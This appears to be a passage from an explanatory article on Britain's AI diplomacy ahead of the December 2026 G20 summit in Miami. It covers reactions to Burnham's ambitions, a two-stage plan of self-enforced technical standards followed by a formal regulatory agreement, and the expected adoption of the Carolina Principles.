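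The first reactions were mixed. In an article quoted by The Week, Robert Booth of the Guardian wrote that Burnham could shape the world's response to AI, and compared the role Burnham wants to Harold Macmillan's as a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev. Lord Clement-Jones said the principles needed a lot of work. An anonymous Labour MP told Politico that the government's approach was a mess and that Beijing and Washington had no idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

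Some British officials have a two-stage plan. They would first seek technical standards, many already under discussion, that AI companies could largely enforce themselves. Later they would seek a formal agreement on regulation, which they expect the United States, China or both to resist. The first stage could therefore succeed without producing a binding rule. Andrew Strait, who worked at AISI until August, told Politico that fully developed standards would take years.

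As of 4 December 2026, the G20's leaders had not yet met at Trump's golf club near Miami, where Britain will take over the presidency. The United States had cut back the agenda months earlier, according to Patrick (2026) in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*. Officials expect the war in Ukraine to dominate, with no separate session on AI. Burnham may speak about AI, but despite the urgency of his warning, his officials plan to promote the four principles in private and leave detailed negotiation to 2027. Ministers intend the leaders to adopt the Carolina Principles at the summit, so Burnham may begin his presidency just after the G20 has advised its members not to create new AI regulators.
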